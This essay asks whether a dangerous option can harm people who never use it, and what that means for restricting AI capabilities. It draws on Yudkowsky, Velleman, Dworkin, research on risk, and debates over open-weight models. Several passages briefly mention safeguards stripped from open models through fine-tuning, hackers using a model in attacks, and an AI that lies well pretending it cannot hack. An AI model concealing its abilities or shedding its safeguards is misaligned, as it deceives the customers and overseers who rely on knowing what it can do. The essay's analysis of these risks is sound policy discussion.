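# Can a Dangerous Option Do Harm Without Being Used, and Does That Justify Restricting AI Capabilities?

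## What does it mean for an unused option to do harm?

An option is an action that a person can take, whether or not they take it. Economists and philosophers have mostly assumed that an extra option does its holder no harm, because anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. A minority has argued that some options leave people worse off even if nobody ever takes them. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence (AI), where developers must decide whether to publish systems that could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, illustrates the minority view with a Devil who has the power to grant wishes but never grants one. He follows a man around and makes his life miserable purely by offering him things that he never accepts.

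The obvious reply is that the man can say no. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of course notes on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, explains that people who do not want the extra option can supposedly ignore it and be no worse off, while people who do want it are better off. Dworkin thinks this reasoning is false. Yudkowsky accepts the reply for a perfectly rational chooser, who would carry on as before after hearing of a worse alternative, but doubts that it holds for human beings.

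Let u(x, M) be how well a person's life goes when they do x and M is the full set of things they could have done. The reply assumes that the options a person doesn't take make no difference to u, so that u(x, {x, y}) = u(x, {x}). If that were true, adding an option y could never worsen the best result available to them. The assumption is false for the Devil's victim, who is harmed even though he declines. Declining y is still his best move, but it leaves him worse off than if he had never heard of y, so u(x, {x, y}) < u(x, {x}).

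But the man in the story would be just as wretched if the Devil only pretended to have his powers, so perhaps his misery comes from believing the option exists, rather than from the option itself. Whether a danger can harm someone who never learns of it is a separate question. Philosophers discuss it as pure risk, meaning a risk that never leads to the harm risked and that the person at risk doesn't know about.

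Mere availability means that someone has an option but never uses it. Theorists disagree about what having an option requires. According to Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, some look mainly at whether other people prevent the action, while others, including Schmidt, also require that nature and the person's own abilities allow it. The stricter definition suits dangerous technology better. A man who has a laboratory manual but cannot follow it does not have the option of doing what it describes, but a machine that walked him through it might give him that option.

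### The comparative account of harm

Whether the Devil harms anybody depends on what counts as harm. On the comparative account, a leading view, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the formal version, on which an event e is overall harmful for a subject S if and only if S is better off in the closest possible world where e does not occur than S is as a result of e. That world is the way things would have gone if e had not happened and as little else as possible had changed.

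For an unused option, e is the option becoming available. We compare the pestered man with the same man doing the same things but with nobody pestering him. He accepts no offer in either case and is happier in the second, so on this account the offers harm him. An option can therefore do harm under this definition even if nobody acts on it. The harm need not be a wrong, since someone who injures an attacker in justified self-defence harms him without wronging him.

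The word "overall" matters when the event is the release of an AI model, because a release brings many options at once. A woman who loses sleep over what strangers might do with the model may also use it as a free tutor and come out ahead. The release then did her no overall harm, even though the dangerous part of it did her no good. To isolate the effect of the dangerous ability, we have to compare the actual release with a release of the same model without that ability. Comparing it with no release measures the effect of the whole model, which may well be different.

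Two of the problems philosophers have found in the account bear on AI. The first is preemption. Suppose a developer releases a model a week before a rival would have published an equally capable one. People would have been hardly better off without the earlier release, so the account implies that it did little or no harm, even if it plainly caused some damage. The second concerns omissions. Someone who does not receive a present is worse off than they would have been with it, yet few would say that whoever kept the present harmed them. A developer who holds back a useful model also leaves people worse off than they might have been. Whether or not that counts as harming them, it is a loss that anyone arguing for restriction has to address.

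### Three claims and two positions

Suppose that a company publishes a model able to find and exploit flaws in hospital computers. Someone who objects might mean any of three things:

- The model harms people even if nobody ever turns it on a hospital (harm without use).
- Publishing it makes an attack more likely (a higher chance of use).
- An attack, if it comes, hurts patients (harm from use).

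Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence of use, and of harm from use to the extent that the attacks succeeded. It does not show that the model increased the number of attacks, since the hackers might have managed with other tools, and it has no bearing on whether a model can do harm without being used.

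We can tell the claims apart by supposing that the probability of use is zero. This rules out both harm from use and any increase in the chance of that harm, so any harm that remains is harm without use.

Arguments about harmful options often fail this test. Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension of Patient Choice?*, argues that a patient may suffer harm when the law gives her the option of a doctor's help in dying. His conclusion rests on the harm of a wrongful death, in which the patient requests help that she would not have requested had it never become a live option, or requests it out of a vice of character, such as too little confidence in her own judgement. In both cases, the patient has taken the option. This is a serious argument that an offer can raise the chance of use and that harm can follow, but it does not settle how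 a patient fares if she turns the offer down. One reader of *Harmful Options* made a similar mistake in remarking that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than a blind choice between a lady and two tigers. It is better only because the chooser may open the wrong door.

Schmidt makes a related distinction between what is bad about having choice as such and what is bad about the results of choosing a particular option. Money lets people buy cigarettes, but he argues that it would be misguided to cut everybody's income for that reason when a government can regulate cigarettes instead. His distinction does not quite match the one between harm without use and harm through use. The Devil's offers may hurt because of what they are, however few there are, even if nobody accepts any. His practical advice still applies to AI, because if the trouble lies in one ability of a model, that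 is a reason to deal with that ability before dealing with the model as a whole.

A person can also either hold an option or be exposed to others who hold it. The Devil's victim holds the option himself, while a tenant whose neighbours all have keys to her flat is exposed to theirs. The advice to decline helps only a holder, because the tenant cannot decline on her neighbours' behalf. Their option remains merely available only as long as none of them uses a key, and she has no control over that. Stanners concentrates on the person who receives the new option and notes only in passing that society in general may suffer too.

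Anyone who can run an openly released AI model gains the option of misusing it and, like everyone else, is exposed to strangers who have the same option. Yudkowsky's Devil and Schmidt's discussion of too much choice concern the people who hold an option, whereas most of the fear about AI concerns the people exposed to it. Applying a conclusion about holders to the exposed requires a separate argument.

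### Open weights and the ways of restricting a capability

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that developers adjust during training. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers publish the weights but keep the training data and full code to themselves. The danger depends on the weights, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and strip out the developer's safeguards at little cost. A later opinion piece by the same authors, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, points to thousands of versions on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, with the safeguards deliberately removed.

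The alternative is for the company to keep the weights and run the model on its own machines, giving users access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, the company can then monitor what users ask for and update its protections, but it largely loses both abilities once it publishes the weights. The service's filters do not necessarily carry over to a downloaded copy. For this reason, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek plans to test models intended for download with the service's protections switched off, and assesses the two channels separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when a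 model's weights are open.

A capability restriction is any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from some users. Ding and Anderson describe recent instances of the main kinds:

- **Withholding weights.** The Chinese company Alibaba presented the latest edition of its Qwen series without publishing the weights.
- **Limiting access.** The American developer Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work.
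- **Reducing the ability in the model itself.** Tencent, another Chinese company, cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

Machine unlearning, one technique for reducing an ability, aims to erase selected knowledge from a model. Özcan and colleagues call it promising but report that some researchers criticize such methods because they can weaken useful capabilities and users may find ways around them.

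These measures differ in who still holds the dangerous option. If Tencent's cuts hold, nobody who downloads Hy4 gets the option of using the missing functions. Under limited access, the company and the selected organisations hold the option, while everyone else can't have it but is still exposed to those who do. Withholding weights has a similar result, since the company keeps the complete model. A restriction that spares people the burden of holding a dangerous option may therefore do less for people who fear others having it.

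### The argument for restriction

With the terms settled, the argument from unused options to capability restriction runs as follows:

1. An unused option can harm a person, whether they hold it or are exposed to others who do.
2. Releasing a model with open weights hands a dangerous option to everyone.
3. Preventing the harm that an unused option does is a reason to restrict the capability.
4. That reason outweighs the benefits of access.

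If all four steps hold, developers or governments should keep the dangerous capability out of open release, even if nobody would ever misuse it.

Step 1 needs a separate test for each position. For holders, the question is how an option they never take can leave them worse off. For the exposed, it is whether people are harmed merely because others could hurt them, even if the others never do. Someone who thinks they are not may still hold that being in another's power wrongs people without harming them. There are also more tangible losses to look for, in what people give up because a dangerous capability exists.

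Step 2 is overstated because, on Schmidt's reading of an option, only people with suitable hardware and enough skill acquire one, not everyone. Hardware requirements vary greatly between models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others. However, a capable model can make up for missing skill. They also report a broad consensus that future models will probably give motivated users of average expertise significant help with tasks from cyberattacks to creating new pathogens. But as more people acquire the option, it becomes harder to believe that it will stay unused, as step 1 requires. Step 2 therefore depends on how likely a widely available option is to stay unused.

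Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because a genuine reason can still carry very little weight and some restrictions may leave the harm in place. It also matters how companies and governments now restrict dangerous AI capabilities, and on what grounds, because they may be relying only on harm from use.

Step 4 depends on the usual way of weighing risks against benefits when deciding whether to release a model, and on what people lose when a developer or government restricts access. The usual method weighs the probability and severity of misuse against the benefits of access. It assumes that having an option makes its use more likely and that its use does harm, but it doesn't need to assume that an unused option does harm. If the first two claims already justify a restriction, the example of the Devil's victim only strengthens the case. The example could change the decision only if the expected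 harm from misuse is smaller than the benefits of access and the harm from unused options is large enough to make up the difference.

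## How can an option that I never take leave me worse off?

The Devil's victim appears in a thought experiment, so we need to know whether anything in ordinary life resembles his case. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can do better when he is unable to make a concession. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is more choice better than less?* (1982, reprinted 1988) described several other ways in which choices can hurt. The philosopher David Velleman drew on both of them in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) to argue against giving patients a legal right to help in dying.

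Velleman argues that gaining an option can leave people worse off even if they choose perfectly, as he grants the people in his examples do, because it can lower the value of everything they might do, including carrying on as before. This contradicts the common assumption that people can ignore an option they don't want. On that assumption, if taking an option would change someone's position by e, having it is worth max(0, e), which is never negative. Some of the harm in his examples does come from using the option, because in several of them the wise choice is to take it.

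### Bargaining and threats

Schelling's examples come mostly from negotiation. In one that Velleman retells, a union leader is in a stronger position if his members refuse to consider a pay cut than if they let him accept one. Suppose the members value their present pay at 100, a cut at 90 and a strike at 80, and management would rather maintain present pay than face a strike. If the leader has no power to accept a cut, management maintains present pay. If he has that power, management can hold out for a cut, and he must choose between a cut and a strike. He sensibly accepts the cut, and his members end up 10 worse off than if they had denied him that power.

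In this example, the leader uses his power to accept a cut. He would leave it unused only if the members preferred a strike to a cut, and if management knew that, it would have no reason to hold out. Management would hold out only if it misjudged the members. The strike would then go ahead, and the members would suffer because their leader had the power to concede, even though he never used it. So in this simple version, a power to concede can hurt people who don't use it, but only if the other side makes a mistake.

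An option can harm me more directly by giving someone a reason to threaten me. Velleman describes a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe, because robbers have little reason to threaten someone who can't. If they do come, he is right to open the safe at gunpoint, but he can still wish he had never had the option. Even if the robbers panic and run before he touches the lock, he has had a gun pointed at him because he could open the safe. However, robbers act on what they believe, so a cashier who only looks as if he can open the safe is in just as much danger and has no way to give them what they want.

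According to Stanners, Dworkin's own version has a bank teller who knows the combination. Dworkin also discusses a doomsday machine and the prisoner's dilemma. The machine retaliates automatically against any attack, which makes its owner's threats more credible because the owner cannot relent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had been able to. This is a poor example of harm from an unused option, since the harm comes from both people using theirs.

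Staff at an AI company can face the same problem as the cashier. If the company withholds the weights of a dangerous model, the employees with access to them have something that thieves want and can't get elsewhere. Publishing the weights would end this particular danger to the staff, because nobody needs to threaten an engineer for a file that anyone can download. Considering this mechanism alone, restricting a capability to a few people makes those few worse off.

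### Deciding, and answering for the decision

An extra option also takes effort to consider. Stanners gives the examples of a patient weighing up a complicated and relatively untried operation, and a saver whose pension provider adds new schemes to its list. Both have more work to do, however good they are at making decisions, even if they end up with what they would have had anyway. Yudkowsky makes the same point about computers in *Harmful Options*. A chess program could be invincible with a single line of code if the winning move were the only legal one, whereas a real program uses computing power to consider moves it will never play.

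The effort of deciding is one of the most direct ways an unused option can harm me, because nobody else has to act. The harm is usually small, though it grows when the options are complicated or nearly equal in value. Someone with no wish to make a pathogen will not spend long deciding against it.

Having an option can make me responsible for more. Dworkin's example is a pregnant woman who learns that her fetus has Down's syndrome. As Pomona College's course notes explain, prenatal tests and legal abortion have together made having a child with the condition more a matter of choice than it used to be. If she continues the pregnancy, other people can hold her responsible for an outcome that they would once have put down to chance. Stanners points out that the woman is causally responsible because the outcome now depends on her. As a result, whichever way she decides, she feels social and legal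 pressure to choose "responsibly" in the moral sense.

Stith (2011), a law professor, argues in *Her Choice, Her Problem* that an unused option can also reduce the help people receive. Suppose the law allows people to sell a kidney. A woman who sells one and falls ill will get less sympathy than someone who lost a kidney to cancer, because her friends will say that she brought it on herself. But a poor woman who keeps both kidneys may also get less sympathy, since a relative can refuse her a loan by saying that she could have sold one. If the sale were illegal, nobody could blame her for not selling. Stith applies this argument to parents who decline an abortion and to sick people who decline help in dying. He accepts that love or a marriage vow may still keep a family together, but he claims that having had a choice sharply weakens three things that usually bind relatives: responsibility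 for having caused someone's need, sympathy for her plight, and regard for her as a person rather than a thing.

An option can create a duty to use it. In a revised version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman observes that we sometimes turn down a generous favour because the other person would feel obliged to do it if they had the option. We say it would be "too much to ask", although we haven't asked for anything. He fears that a right to die would put patients under the same kind of obligation towards families who bear the cost of their care.

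### Losing the default

Velleman's most original point is that an offer takes away an option. Once I invite you to dinner, you can accept or refuse, but you can no longer be absent without having decided anything. Staying home by default may have been the best outcome for you, even if refusing is now the worst, so you can sensibly accept the invitation and still wish it had never arrived. In Stanners's analysis, declining is a burden partly because it is a chore and partly because you have to reveal your preference to the host.

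An offer can also do harm through what it implies. If a teacher offers extra lessons to a student who doesn't need them, the student may lose so much confidence that he comes to need them. Asking him first whether he wants the offer could do the same harm, because the question also implies that he needs help. Velleman concludes that avoiding harm sometimes means withholding an option without consulting the person.

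Suppose a man's wellbeing is 10 if nobody ever challenges him to a duel, 6 if someone challenges him and he declines, and 5 if he fights. Once challenged, he declines, because 6 is better than 5. He never fights, but being given the option still leaves him 4 worse off, because the challenge lowers his wellbeing from not fighting from 10 to 6. People who assume that the option did him no harm because he was free to decline it miss this loss, since they compare only the 6 from declining with the 5 from fighting.

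Velleman ranks the outcomes differently. According to *Authenticity and Enhancement*, a blog post on his argument, a man may do better to accept a challenge than to lose face, and better still if nobody challenges him. If declining is worth 4 instead of 6, the man fights and ends up at 5. He has made the best choice available and lost more than in the first version, but he has used the option, so this is no longer a case of harm from mere availability. A law against duelling helps him in both versions by letting him refuse without losing honour.

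Even in the first version, where the man never used his option to fight, his challenger used the option to challenge. If duelling had been legal and nobody had ever issued a challenge, the man would have stayed at 10, unless the fear of a challenge had already changed how he lived. The host who sends the invitation and the teacher who offers the lessons have also acted. In these cases the offer does the harm, and an option can exist for years without anyone offering it.

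Velleman thinks a right to die is like an invitation that nobody can escape. We normally treat a person's existence as a given. Once the law lets a patient choose death, other people can see him as alive by choice, and they may expect him to justify living. That is hard for someone very ill in a culture that admires independence. His care may be expensive and exhausting for his relatives, and because the subject is taboo, he will have to guess what they think. Illness may have left him little to enjoy except their company and respect, so losing those by refusing to die could take away what made his life worth living. Some patients will live on under that burden and others will reasonably choose death, though they would have been better off without the option. Stith cites a 2011 survey for the British disability organisation Scope in which 70 per cent of disabled people were concerned that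 legalisation would put pressure on others to end their lives early. The survey is evidence that people fear this pressure, but not of how many patients would feel it.

An option can also do good without being used, as it did for Brittany Maynard. She was 29 and had brain cancer when doctors gave her six months to live, and she moved from California to Oregon because the law there would let a doctor prescribe drugs she could use to end her life. In *My right to death with dignity at 29*, Maynard (2014) wrote that she had kept the drugs for weeks and that having them had brought her tremendous relief and a sense of peace. Snopes reports that she ended her life on 1 November 2014, so she did eventually use the option. But the relief came earlier, while she could still change her mind, and she would have had it even if the tumour had killed her first.

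*An Institutional Right to Die* (2016) uses her case against Velleman. Patients in Oregon must see doctors several times and may need a psychological examination, so they have to justify dying far more than living. This is a good answer to the fear that officials will press people to die, but a weaker one to Velleman's main worry, about what a patient's family will think of a refusal. The essay concedes that some patients may struggle to explain to their families why they are still alive. It also calls Velleman's view paternalistic. He had already replied that paternalism means keeping options from people who might use them unwisely, whereas he assumes that patients choose perfectly and objects to the harm we do them by asking.

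The blog post *Making Suicide an Option* (2009) raises a more awkward problem for him. The burden he describes exists only because other people think badly of a dependent life. If everyone respected such a life as he does, patients would have nothing to fear from the option. People might also keep treating life as a given after the law changed, which would preserve the default. Whether a legal option removes the default therefore depends on how people respond, which philosophers can't settle by argument.

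Velleman accepts that the option of euthanasia helps some patients and hurts others, but he argues that no general rule could tell the two groups apart in advance. He would let doctors offer it without obliging them to, and in 1992 he wrote that he was "very far from an all-things-considered judgment".

The loss of a default matters most for options that a respectable person might be expected to take. Nobody will ask the owner of an AI model to explain why he hasn't used it to attack a hospital. He still refrains by default, as he did before he downloaded the model, so this mechanism does him no harm.

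### Temptation and spoiled pleasures

Yudkowsky is more interested in how an unused option can spoil what we do choose. He imagines a computer game with a side passage, always visible, that takes the player past every enemy to the goal and gives him everything he would have earned on the way. A player who wants the challenge will ignore the passage, but he may enjoy the game less because he knows he could have skipped every fight. Some of his readers recognised the problem, including one who played the fantasy game *Skyrim* at a high difficulty and was tempted to switch to an easier setting after every hard battle.

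He gives two further reasons why a rejected option might spoil a chosen one. The first is that losses hurt people roughly twice as much as equal gains please them. Someone who picks a dessert from a menu of 14 gives up 13 others and may feel each as a small loss. The second is that people judge what they chose by comparing it with the alternatives. The same luxury car that would have impressed its buyer beside an ordinary saloon looks slow beside a Ferrari and inefficient beside a Prius.

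The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave temptation an exact form in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They value a whole menu of options, A, before the person chooses from it:

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v

Here u measures how good an item is in the person's calm judgement, and v measures how tempting it is. Both maximums are taken over everything on the menu. The person chooses the item with the highest u + v. If a different item is the most tempting, resisting it makes the person worse off.

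Suppose that salad has u = 5 and v = 0, while cake has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only salad is worth (5 + 0) − 0 = 5. If we add cake, the person still eats salad, because its total of u + v is higher, 5 against 4. But the most tempting item on the menu now has v = 2, so the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3, even though the person never eats the cake.

Resisting the cake can leave the person worse off by at most 3, because if the cake's v rises above 3, its total overtakes the salad's and the person gives in. That limit is exactly how much worse cake is than salad in the person's cool judgement, so in this model resisting an option never leaves someone worse off than giving in to it would. If the cake had v = 0, it wouldn't tempt the person at all, and the menu would still be worth 5. Similarly, a dangerous ability in an AI model will hardly trouble a person who has never felt any wish to use it.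 Resisting it burdens the people who feel drawn to misuse, and they are also the most likely to give in.

The model describes a preference for shorter menus, which doesn't by itself show that a longer menu harms anyone. That conclusion also requires the effort of resisting to be a real harm. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who had refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who had eaten one or had never been offered one. This line of research has not held up well. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues at 23 laboratories tested the general idea that self-control drains a limited supply of mental energy. They used a different task and found an effect close to zero. Resisting temptation can still be unpleasant, even if it doesn't worsen later test performance.

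### Sorting the harms

Stanners lists nine harms, seven from Dworkin and two from Velleman. The table below keeps his list and most of his examples, and adds whether each harm can affect someone who declines the option and what else must be true for the harm to occur.

| Harm | Example | Can it hurt someone who declines? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making costs | A longer list of pension schemes | Yes | Nothing |
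| Responsibility | Continuing a pregnancy after a test for Down's syndrome | Yes | Others hold her answerable |
| Pressure to conform | Avoiding the mixed dormitory that most students choose | Yes | Others take the option |
| A change in an existing choice | Giving blood where people can also sell it | Yes | The donor feels that giving matters less |
| Becoming a target | Knowing the combination to a safe | Yes | Robbers believe it |
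| Unfair privilege | Buying one's way out of conscription | Not directly; society loses solidarity | Only some people have the option |
| Giving in, or making a mistake | Drink or drugs | No | The holder takes the option |
| Loss of the default | A dinner invitation | Yes | Someone makes the offer |
| Harmful implication | An offer of extra lessons | Yes | The student reads it as a judgement |

The burden of deciding is the only harm that requires just the option and a person who considers it. Almost every other harm depends on what somebody else does or believes, or on how the person with the option interprets the situation. Dworkin's worry about temptation is that a person will give in. The list therefore leaves out the harm in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where their example is of a person who resists temptation but is still worse off for having to resist it.

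The philosopher Peter Singer argued that a market in blood makes altruism unnecessary, because anything that nobody gives can still be bought. Stanners partly disagrees, replying that people can give as selflessly as before but feel that their gift is needed less. Donors who stop giving for this reason have lost a motive, but they still have the option to give.

Stanners then adds two harms of his own, one from weak character and one from what he calls the context of choice. A person may have poor willpower, too low an opinion of herself or too little confidence in her judgement, and a new option gives her a chance to act on that weakness. The setting may also make some feature of an option stand out more than it should, as when she is drawn to a pension scheme because it is popular. He argues that none of the harms Dworkin and Velleman describe depends on adverse features of the setting,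 and that almost none depends on weak character. His additions harm people mostly by leading them to choose badly, so most of this harm comes from using the option. The main exception is a person who lacks confidence and declines an offer, but suffers more than others do when she has to justify her refusal.

### How strong is the evidence?

*When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, reports the best-known experiment on too much choice. Of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams, 30 per cent bought one, compared with 3 per cent at a display of 24. If extra options regularly had effects this large, unused options would be a serious public problem.

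Larger selections don't seem to leave people worse off on average. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, combined the results of 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Results varied widely, and larger selections put people off in some studies and attracted them in others.

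*Choice Overload* (2015), by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman, examined 99 results from about 7,200 participants to look for a pattern in that variation. Overload depended on how complex the options were, how difficult the task was, how unsure people were of their preferences, and what they were trying to do, such as buying or only browsing. Overload is therefore real in some conditions, but most people meet a dangerous option in nearly the opposite conditions. Somebody who knows that he doesn't want to attack a power station has a clear preference and an easy decision. We can't infer from research on jam and chocolate how people feel about grave choices such as Velleman's, and the research gives little reason to expect that one more unwanted function in an AI model will make its users miserable.

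It is also hard to infer how well people's lives are going from how they feel. According to one reader of *Harmful Options*, the philosopher David Schmidtz got Barry Schwartz, the psychologist who popularised the idea of too much choice, to admit that being anxious and confused is not the same as being worse off on balance. The story is second-hand, but the distinction is fair, since a patient may find it upsetting to choose between treatments and still be glad to have the choice.

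Experiments on social media provide much stronger evidence that people can wish a product didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, with real payments at stake. If other students stayed on, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But users would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at the university, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. They used the platforms because others did, and would have preferred that the platforms didn't exist. Students without accounts were also willing to pay for the others to leave.

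A student with no account on the platform is worse off because the platform exists, since she misses the jokes and party invitations shared there. But she misses them only because other people use it. If nobody did, its existence wouldn't harm her. The pressure to conform in Stanners's list also depends on other people taking the option. These cases show that an option can hurt a person who never takes it, but not that it can hurt anyone when nobody takes it, which is the claim an argument from mere availability depends on.

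### Who may take an option away?

Even if an unused option harms the person who has it, we still have to ask who may remove it. Maynard asked who had the right to tell her that she didn't deserve the choice. The question is easiest when people ask for the restriction themselves. Dworkin describes a person who knows that drink will tempt him at a party and arranges in advance for friends to limit what he has. Dworkin also says that he would not want a telephone number that set off a bomb, because he might dial it by mistake. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, the person would pay up to 2 to have the cake taken off the menu.

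Removing people's options is harder to justify when they haven't asked for it. An early commenter on *Harmful Options* asked who we trust to remove our choices, and whether they may do so even if we don't trust them. Another contributor answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are an exception because they know much more than their children, usually care about them and have a long history of doing the job. An AI company or a government can't say all of that about its relationship with the public.

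Velleman's arguments avoid part of this difficulty because he wants to stop people from making harmful offers, and refraining from offering something takes less authority than confiscating it. A developer who never publishes a dangerous ability is like a host who sends no invitation, but a law that forbids every developer to publish needs more justification. Velleman also accepts that a right can outweigh the harm an option does. Patients may refuse treatment because nobody may drug or cut them against their will, and this gives some of them the option of ending their lives. That option may hurt them just as an offer of euthanasia would, but he thinks we have to tolerate the harm to protect the right. Anyone who wants to restrict an option for the sake of the people who hold it must also consider those who value having it, as Maynard did.

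### The advantage of being unable

The union leader and the cashier benefit from being unable to do something because other people treat them differently as a result. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts extends this to AI systems in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (2026). She argues that greater ability can make an agent less useful when others have to trust it, even if it would never misuse the ability.

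She gives several reasons. We trust a promise more when it comes from someone who would find it hard to break. People's faces usually show what they feel, and we are wary of those who can control theirs completely. We also rely on character being hard to change. A friend who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind, but a creature that could take on any personality might act kind for five years and then stop. We also feel safer with people who can do only limited damage. A babysitter may prefer a child who can't pick locks or start fires, and a business may prefer a human accountant to a brilliant AI system if it knows that the AI could hack its accounts and the human couldn't.

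Grace suggests that AI may already surpass people in skills that count against it, such as lying smoothly, switching between personalities and hacking. AI systems may therefore not become more employable with each new ability in some kinds of work. The disadvantage comes from having to deal with others, and Grace knows of no case in which a creature alone in the universe would be better off less capable.

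This gives a developer a commercial reason to cut a dangerous ability out of a model, whether or not anyone would have used it. But customers have to be able to check that the model lacks the ability. The union leader's position is strong because his members can refuse a pay cut in public, while an AI system that is good at lying could pretend that it can't hack. A removable filter would reassure customers less than a real lack of the ability, and anyone who has the weights of an open model may be able to add the ability through further training.

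The argument also doesn't depend on anyone being afraid without cause. The business that turns down the AI accountant may be turning down a system that would have kept perfect accounts for 20 years, but it can't know that when it has to decide. In that case, the developer loses a sale and the business loses a good accountant because of an ability the system would never have used.

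## Is it a harm that others could hurt me, if they never do?

The business that turned down the AI accountant feared an ability that someone else would have. Most people are in that position with dangerous technology, since they never hold the option and so can't decline it. Philosophers and lawyers have used examples involving guns, traps and drunk drivers to ask whether such a danger harms people if it never materializes.

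Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, begins with a woman, Target, who is asleep when her housemate, Shooter, points a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. This is a pure risk, because Target comes to no harm and doesn't know that she was in danger. If Shooter confessed in the morning, Target might be terrified, buy a lock or move out. Bowen agrees that these could be harms, but he sets them aside because they come from finding out, and Target may never find out.

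On the comparative account, we compare Target's life with the one she would have had if Shooter had stayed in her own room. Target wakes at the same time and has the same day in both lives, so Shooter has harmed her only if being at risk is bad for her in itself. Finkelstein (2003) defends that claim in *Is risk a harm?* as the Risk Harm Thesis, the view that exposing someone to a risk of harm itself harms them.

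Shooter did use one option when she pulled the trigger, so her game isn't strictly an example of mere availability. A revolver that she kept in a drawer would be. But if pulling the trigger did Target no harm, keeping the gun in a drawer wouldn't have harmed her either, so the thesis can be true of the gun in the drawer only if it is true of the game.

Pure risk also requires some chance that the gun will fire. Assuming a zero probability of use was convenient for isolating harm without use, but it rules out pure risk. If pure risk is a harm, it is an odd one, because people suffer it even if nobody uses the option, but only because somebody might have.

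### The trap on the path

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that the harm is to a person's autonomy. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people direct their own lives only if they have a variety of options. Suppose someone lays a trap on a path. A walker who goes another way notices nothing, but she has lost the option of stepping safely where the trap lies. With enough traps around her, she would have nowhere safe to go, even if she never knew about them. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can narrow a person's options in the same way, and so harm her without affecting her body, property or peace of mind.

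He doesn't claim that every risk does this. He says in a note that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from him in his working life in the city.

The legal scholar Anthony Sebok doubts that risk takes options away. In *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of Oberdiek's article for the online law journal JOTWELL, he imagines someone pointing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at you while you eat dinner. The gunman pulls the trigger and nothing happens. He made your plans more likely to fail, but he didn't reduce the number of things you could choose to do, and once the danger has passed your options are the same as before.

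A comment below the review compares two cases. In the first, a gunman will kill you only if you sit still in your chair. In the second, a contraption will kill you if you move at all. If you intend to stay in the chair, the gunman is clearly the more serious threat. Counting lost options makes the contraption look worse, because it removes every option except sitting still, while the gunman removes only that one.

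Bowen makes a similar point about Target, who is asleep and isn't choosing anything. Shooter risked ending all her future choices, but risking a loss of autonomy is different from causing one. In Bowen's example, a person goes through door A without knowing that somebody has locked door B. Even if the lock spoiled her first choice, she is perfectly free when she reaches the next pair of doors. The person who locked door B affected her later choice only by risking that she would never get to make it.

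Babies are also a problem for Oberdiek's view, because a baby has no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette with a baby is no less serious than playing it with an adult. Not everyone accepts Raz's view, either. On some theories, a choice is autonomous if the person endorses the desire behind it on reflection and the lack of an acceptable alternative wasn't her reason for making it. A locked door that she never tries and doesn't know about doesn't affect whether her choice meets those conditions.

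These objections are weaker against the trap example than against the revolver example, because the trap changes what would happen to anyone who stepped on that spot. Someone who accepts Raz's view can reasonably say that the walker has lost something. But very few risks resemble a trap in this respect, and Bowen concludes that even if lost autonomy makes some pure risks harmful, it can't be the general reason why pure risks matter.

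### Wanting not to be at risk

Finkelstein's simpler explanation is that people would rather not be at risk, and that frustrating their preferences leaves them worse off. This relies on a desire theory of wellbeing, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they know they have got it. Shooter could then harm Target while Target is asleep, by frustrating her wish not to be at risk.

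People want many things that are bad for them, so some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Oberdiek objects that this makes risk disappear. A fully informed Target would know whether the gun was going to fire, and if it wasn't, she would have nothing to object to. Bowen thinks the desire theory can survive this. He imagines a man who wants a slice of cherry pie but has a cherry allergy that causes a reaction half the time. Before he eats, the man can know all about his allergy without knowing whether this slice will cause a reaction, so he can still dislike the risk.

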